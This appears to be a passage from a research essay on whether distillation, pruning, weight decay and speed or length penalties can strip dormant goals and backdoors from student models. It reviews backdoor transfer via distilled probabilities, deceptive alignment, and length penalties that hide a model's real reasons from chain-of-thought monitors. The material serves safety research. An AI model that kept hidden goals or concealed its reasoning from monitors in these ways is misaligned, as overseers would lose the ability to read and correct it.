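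The calculation depends on the student starting close to the teacher. In a network with different random weights, the same parameters do different jobs, so there is no particular reason to expect a step that matches the teacher's numbers to move the student towards a preference for owls. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) likewise says that the two models must share the structures that connect a trait to a shift in the numbers.

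This account also fits Lee and colleagues' bilingual student. Training on outputs moves a network only in directions that change those outputs, and it stops when they match the teacher's, so whatever else the network contained at the start can stay. A network with random weights starts without that content, and matching the teacher's outputs does not require it to learn that content.

A strictly unexercised goal changes none of the teacher's outputs on training inputs, so JΔ is zero and the goal wouldn't pass to a student, even one that started from the same initial weights as the teacher. But a student that started as a copy of a model with the goal would keep it, because training would have no difference in outputs to correct.

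Newer experiments weaken the claim that a shared starting point is necessary. Tang and colleagues used number lists to distill animal preferences from small teacher models into small student models that differed from them in starting weights, the order of training data, or both. They counted a transfer only when the student gave the animal a higher probability than did any of the control students, whose teacher had no preference.

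| What teacher and student had in common | Runs with transfer | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different model families | 14% | 2.5 points |

A trait can cross between unrelated models, but only weakly. Many of the strongest crossings came after training long enough to harm the student's general language ability. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no crossing in either direction between larger OLMo and Qwen models. All these students had already learned from large amounts of text, so they may have had similar associations that helped the trait cross, which Lee and colleagues' fresh student lacked.

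The amplified overseer is a human assisted by copies of the student, so the assistants and the student share a starting point. The overseer's answers may therefore carry traces of the copies' preferences. The human writes the final answer, which should remove many of these traces, and a goal that affects no answers leaves none. But if the copies have a slight habit that shows in their wording, the student is the network most likely to pick it up.

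### Text or probabilities

How much a student inherits also depends on which of its teacher's outputs it trains on. For teachers, Mansurov and colleagues used the models they had trained to refuse. The training data was either 3,000 ordinary questions or 3,000 number lists. Some students trained on the teacher's text, and others trained to match its probabilities for each next token. Students the same size as their teacher started from the same base model.

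The students that trained on text did not inherit the backdoor. They refused 1.72 percent of triggered requests on average, compared with 2.19 percent for models that had no teacher. Students that matched probabilities refused 20.47 percent on average, and one refused 85.5 percent. The trigger for that student was made of common words, such as "name" and "many", which also appear in ordinary questions. But with the made-up word "BadMagic" as the trigger, the Gemma student still refused 41.5 percent of the time after matching probabilities on ordinary questions.

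This is consistent with the calculation above. The teachers already refused some ordinary requests by mistake, so their probabilities on such requests had probably shifted too. The probabilities show the whole shift, but text shows little of it because it records only one choice at each position. The backdoor didn't pass to a student trained only on the teacher's answers, but it did pass to one trained on the probabilities, which also show how close each answer came to being a refusal.

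Similarly, Tang and colleagues found that when students matched a teacher's probabilities, a preference for bears passed between 26 of 30 pairs of different models. In one of those pairs, almost none of it passed once they excluded animal names from the comparison, so anyone who checked the teacher's probability of "bear" could have seen most of the signal.

Content passes through text more easily when it affects more of a teacher's behaviour. Mansurov and colleagues also trained teachers on the practice questions for ARC-Challenge, a set of school science problems. When a student with 0.6 billion parameters was trained only on number lists from such a teacher, its score on new problems rose from 50.0 to 56.3 percent. With lists from a teacher without that training, it fell to 47.4 percent. Most of these results come from single training runs, so the smaller differences in the study may be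 noise.

Our student is like the students that trained on text, because it learns from a human overseer's written answers and has no probabilities to copy. The risk would be higher if developers later compressed the student into a smaller model by matching its probabilities, because any slight effect of the dormant goal on those probabilities would then be part of the training signal.

### Smaller and pruned networks

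A smaller student has less room, so it might be expected to drop whatever its teacher doesn't need for ordinary work. Mansurov and colleagues' smaller students did inherit less of the backdoor. When students matched probabilities on ordinary questions, with common words as the trigger, the results were as follows:

| Teacher | Refusals by a student of the same size | Refusals by a smaller student |
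|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.7 billion parameters | 69.0% | 19.0% (0.6 billion) |
| Gemma-4B | 85.5% | 56.5% (Gemma-2B) |

This fits the idea that lack of space works against planted content, but doesn't prove it. The smaller students also started from different weights, which alone would have reduced the transfer. And their size didn't stop them from gaining test knowledge. The smaller Qwen student improved more on science questions than the bigger one, though it had more to learn.

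Developers can also shrink a network directly by *pruning* it, or removing the weights or units that seem to matter least. They often judge a unit by how active it is on ordinary inputs. If a dormant goal has units of its own, those units are inactive on such inputs, so they are among the first removed, with no loss in ordinary performance. Zhan and colleagues mention fine-pruning, a 2018 method for image models that combines pruning with further training.

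Pruning is much less effective against content that shares units with useful functions, because those units are active on ordinary questions. Like weight decay, it can remove only the parts that the dormant goal alone uses, such as the link from plan to output. If those parts also share units with useful functions, as superposition allows, developers can't prune them without making the student's ordinary answers worse.

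One response is to damage the whole network and let training repair only what it needs. Lee and colleagues did this by mixing noise into the weights of a model whose unwanted ability they had already suppressed:

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N$$

Here N is a set of random weights, β sets the size of the noise, and α sets how much of the original network is lost. Distilling the undamaged model's outputs into the damaged one then restores what those outputs require and leaves everything else broken. With β at zero, the damage is equivalent to shrinking every weight at once. At the settings used in the last section, weight decay would take about 9,600 steps to shrink an unused weight by 25 percent, while training maintained the useful ones.

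The more Lee and colleagues damaged the network, the harder it became to recover the unwanted ability, and the longer the repair took. At its strongest, the method worked as well as retraining from scratch on filtered data, using 60 to 80 percent of the computation. Weakening the original weights by 20 percent made a noticeable difference for Korean, but multiplication and division required at least 55 percent. Perhaps multiplication shares more machinery with addition than Korean does with English, so that repairing addition partly repairs multiplication, but they didn't test this.

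The method worked less well on a real model. Lee and colleagues applied it to Gemma-2-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters, to remove knowledge related to dangerous weapons. The knowledge became harder to restore, but the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, was 4.88 percent lower on average. They attribute the drop to a repair phase that was far too short, which used only 0.015 percent as much text as the model's original training.

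## Can training be made to charge more for unused goals?

Damaging a network and then repairing it works against content that its answers don't depend on. It is less useful against a goal the network consults when answering, because repairing the answers may also repair the reasoning behind them. But consulting a goal takes extra computation on every question, so developers might make such a goal less likely by leaving the student network little computation to spare.

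### Giving the student only what it needs

The simplest way to make unused goals harder to keep is to train a small student, check whether it is good enough, and train a larger one if it isn't. The first student to pass should have little room for anything else. How much room it has depends on how much developers enlarge the network each time. If each student is twice as large as the last, the failed attempts at most double the total compute, but the final student may be almost twice as large as necessary. If each is only 1 percent larger, training them all takes about 100 times as much compute as training the final one. Even with 1 percent steps, an 8-billion-parameter student could still have almost 80 million spare parameters, enough for over 170 planners the size of the one in the Sokoban network.

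*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* proposes limiting time instead. A network can compute for longer by running its layers several times before it answers. Developers would start training with a small number of runs and add a few more whenever the network didn't perform well enough. At each limit, training should find the simplest program that can do the task in the time available. The honest program needs less time than the consulted one, so it should perform well enough first.

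This works reliably only if each increase in the time limit is no larger than the time the goal adds. Our student takes 320 steps to run all its layers once. If the version that consults the goal needs ten more steps than the plain one, and developers raise the limit by 320 steps at a time, the chance that a limit falls between the two is 10 in 320, or about 3 percent. Otherwise, the same increase makes room for both versions. Adding one layer, or ten steps, at a time would always separate them, at least on the hardest questions. But if most of the decision runs in parallel with other work and delays the answer by only one step, ten-step increases would separate them just one time in ten.

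Developers who limit written reasoning sometimes start with a generous limit and lower it during training. *Phase-Conditioned Reward Shaping for Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes one such method, ThinkPrune. A student trained this way could learn to consult a goal while the limit is high, then store the conclusion once the limit is low. Starting with a low limit avoids this, but it might also prevent the student from learning useful reasoning that takes longer. Nobody seems to have compared how the two approaches affect goals.

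Memory between episodes would weaken any of these limits, and the speed and simplicity post recommends removing it. A ten-step decision adds about 3 percent to one 320-step answer, but only 0.003 percent if the student can decide once and remember the result for 1,000 questions. Without such memory, the student would have to pass its conclusion to its later self another way, such as by leaving information outside the network or influencing its own training. A long episode also makes the added percentage smaller. A 5,000-token answer takes 1.6 million steps, so making the decision once adds only 0.0006 percent.

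### The smallest model that fits the data

Hubinger doubts that developers can limit computation much without making models perform worse. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, he argues that larger models do better because they can run simpler algorithms that take more computation, and simpler algorithms work better on new data.

His evidence is *double descent*. As researchers enlarge a network, its error on new data may fall, then rise, then fall again. Hubinger shows a graph of translation models with internal representations of different sizes. Their error on new text is highest at about the size where they first fit their training data almost perfectly. A developer who chose the smallest model that fits would therefore get the worst one on the graph. Hubinger's explanation is that real-world patterns tend to be simple, but not necessarily fast to compute. He predicts that the peak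 would disappear if one could try models in order of simplicity instead of size. Consistent with this explanation, *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) reports that beyond the peak, larger models fit the training data about as well as smaller ones but can be more compressible.

However, his graph compares models of different widths, not depths. It is therefore evidence against choosing the smallest network, but much weaker evidence against limiting serial depth, where consulting a goal is most likely to slow the student down.

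The peak also depends on how researchers train the models. OpenAI's *Deep double descent* reports it for models trained without early stopping or regularization, which are ways to keep a model from fitting its training data too closely. According to Boaz (2019), in *Deep Double Descent (cross-posted on OpenAI blog)*, the experiments covered image classification with some wrong labels, and translation on two datasets. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) notes that the peak generally doesn't appear in studies of how language models improve with size, perhaps because their developers use these methods.

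Our student might be an exception, because an overseer who spends an hour on each question can't produce many answers. Suppose there are 100,000 answers of 1,000 tokens, and each token contains one bit that the student couldn't have predicted. A network with about 28 million parameters could memorize all of that, at the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured. The smallest student that fits the training answers could be one that memorized them and learned little else.

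Developers can avoid choosing that student by testing on questions they left out of training. The smallest student that answers these new questions well is a much better choice than the smallest one that fits the training questions. The speed and simplicity post also suggests that a moderate speed prior would do little harm to performance, and that developers could use the computation it saves to train on many more examples. But a larger student would often do better, so developers who stop at the first adequate one give up some quality to make an unused goal less likely.

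### Penalizing long answers

So far our student has answered without writing out any reasoning. Many current models first write a *chain of thought*, whose length varies by question. Each token requires another pass through the layers, so penalizing length also penalizes computation. Hubinger suggested in his talk that chain-of-thought reasoning might create a preference for low average computation. Developers now add length penalties to reinforcement learning because shorter answers are cheaper.

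Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, compared three kinds of pressure on answer length. A hard cap cuts off every answer at the same length. This resembles a limit on maximum computation, since shortening an answer already under the cap earns no reward. A relative penalty rewards a correct answer for being shorter than the model's other answers to the same question, so it applies to easy questions too. The third method gives the model a token target and penalizes it for using more or fewer.

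We can estimate what such a penalty would do to a goal that the student writes about. Luc Feron and a co-author used this relative penalty in *Side effects of length penalty in RL* (2026):

$$R = \text{correct} \times \big(1 - \alpha\, s(z)\big), \qquad z = \frac{\text{length} - \text{mean}}{\text{spread}}$$

"Correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean and spread are calculated from the lengths of the model's correct answers to the same question, and s is a curve that rises from 0 to 1 as z increases. Suppose the spread is 1,000 tokens and α is 0.4, one of the values they used. If an answer of average length leaves out 20 tokens of reasoning about copies, its reward rises by about 0.002. Getting one more question wrong in every 400 would lower the student's average reward by the same amount. This is far larger than the loss we estimated for storing a 50-bit goal.

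The student can gain this reward only if some of its answers already omit the reasoning. The penalty compares its answers with one another, so if they all contain the same 20 tokens, none has an advantage. Written reasoning usually varies enough for shorter versions to appear by chance, but the student might never skip a step that every later step relies on.

Some newer length penalties vary with the difficulty of the question. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes one that estimates difficulty from how often the model answers correctly, then penalizes length less on harder questions. This protects useful reasoning, but it also leaves the most room for reasoning about an unused goal on the questions where Hubinger thinks scheming is most likely.

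### Tokens saved and accuracy lost

Length penalties directly test whether speed pressure makes models worse, and the results depend heavily on the type of penalty. In *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026), a penalty of 0.005 per token cut a small model's average answer on school maths problems from 78.4 tokens to 29.4, and its accuracy from 53.9 to 35.6 percent. The model still scored better under the penalty, because accuracy minus 0.005 times the average length rose from 0.147 to 0.209.

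A larger model in *Length Value Model* (2026) lost almost nine points on competition maths for a much smaller saving. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) reports that penalizing the whole answer removes steps the model needs. Scores fell less in *Correct concise and complete multistage training for adaptive reasoning*, which penalizes only what a model writes after it first reaches the correct answer. In *Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization* (2026), Li, Duo and colleagues penalized length only on problems the model had mastered and had already solved more briefly.

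| Penalty | Model or test | Reduction in length | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every token (*Selective Latent Thinking*) | Llama, 1 billion parameters | 62.5% | −18.3 points |
| Length penalty (*Length Value Model*) | Qwen3, 30 billion | 15% | −8.75 points |
| Whole answer (*Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*) | MATH-500 for accuracy, several tests for length | Over 56% | −3.9% |
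| After the first correct answer (*Correct concise and complete multistage training for adaptive reasoning*) | Qwen3, 8 billion | 28% | −1.6 points |
| After the first correct answer (same study) | Qwen3, 32 billion | 40% | −2.5 points |
| Only on mastered problems (Li and colleagues) | Average | 20–40% | None, or a gain |

The models and tests differ, so the table can't be used to rank the methods. It suggests that Hubinger's objection is overstated for mild penalties, since models can often write much less without performing worse. The objection fits strong penalties better. *Implicit Compression Regularization* (2026) found that a stronger penalty reduced accuracy more for the same reduction in length. As the penalty increased, models seemed to go from cutting repetition to thinking too little.

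The most accurate methods aren't necessarily the best at removing a goal. A penalty on text after the first correct answer would miss the consulted student's reasoning, because the student decides to match the overseer before it answers. General penalties don't reliably pick out useless text either. *Drop the Act* (2026) had a language model compare pairs of answers and choose the one with more padding for its length. A model trained with a length penalty did no better in these comparisons than one trained without it. The consulted student's answer depends on its reasoning, so that reasoning isn't padding, and a general penalty should be even less likely to remove it first.

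### Removing a thought or only its wording

A ten-step decision to match the overseer fits easily within one token's computation, so the student can make it without writing anything, and a length penalty would not discourage it. Only longer deliberation, such as working out whether a question is a trap, would have to appear in the text.

A penalty could also push some written reasoning into the network without stopping it. This has happened in experiments with outside influences, such as misleading hints. Lewis-Lim and colleagues gave models medical questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, such as a claim that most colleagues favour it. Another model then read only the reasoning and judged whether the hint had affected the answer. Among an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model's answers that matched the hint, this monitor judged that 6 percent were unaffected by it before training, and 40 percent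 after training with the tightest length target. The hint could still change the model's answer, but the reasoning no longer presented it as the reason.

Most penalties did less damage than this. When the influence was a user's own opinions, the monitor's score never fell by more than 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1, even when the reasoning was up to 70 percent shorter. In *Side effects of length penalty in RL*, as the penalty shortened a model's reasoning, the model became more likely to give a hint as its reason when the hint had changed its answer. The two researchers couldn't explain this. Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought*, suggest that a length penalty makes reasoning harder to read when the model needs more text for its task than the penalty allows.

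Feron and a co-author also found a shortcut that never appeared in the reasoning. They asked a heavily compressed model to move one method out of a piece of code and return the whole program. The model often left out later methods that it should have copied unchanged, and a language model that read its reasoning couldn't detect the omission.

Their spelling test bears more directly on whether a way of thinking disappears or only goes unused. A 4-billion-parameter model had to count the spelling errors in a long text that contained only one. Before training, it checked each word and was right 94 percent of the time. After training with a length penalty, its accuracy fell to 84 percent, and in half of its mistakes it had checked whole paragraphs at once. When the researchers asked it to think step by step, it went back to checking each word, so the penalty had made the slower method less common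 without removing it.

This is what one would expect from how they trained the model. Both this study and Lewis-Lim and colleagues' used adapters, which may only mask what the original weights do. Neither tested a goal of the model's own, and no experiment seems to have measured whether a length penalty removes reasoning about such a goal. To find out, researchers could give a reasoning model a goal that it consults, train copies of it with and without a length penalty, and then change the circumstances so that imitation no longer serves the goal. If the penalized copy still acted on the goal, the penalty would have removed only the written reasoning about it. Developers would then be worse off, because the model would still have the goal but they could no longer read about it.

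Other methods deliberately move reasoning out of the text. *Selective Latent Thinking* compresses parts of the reasoning into the network's hidden states. Developers who count only tokens would miss some of the computation, so they would need to limit the hidden steps too.

### What happens to a dormant goal

Speed pressure has little effect on a dormant goal, because checking the date takes so little time. A length penalty has no effect, because the student never writes about the goal in training. Removing memory between episodes would matter only if the trigger depended on something the student had to keep track of, such as 1,000 questions in a row without supervision. A smaller student could help, since the goal and its link to the planner need space, but its size would have to be extremely precise to leave no room for them.

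Limiting computation could lead a student to store a conclusion in its parameters instead of deriving it from a goal each time. The goal would then go unused, and weight decay could erode it. Limiting computation and then applying weight decay might therefore remove a goal that neither would remove alone.

That would work only if training continued long enough afterwards. Feron and the co-author applied their length penalties for 100 to 160 steps, after the model's main training had ended. Even if they had trained all the weights, 160 steps of weight decay at our earlier settings would have shrunk an idle weight by only about 0.5 percent.
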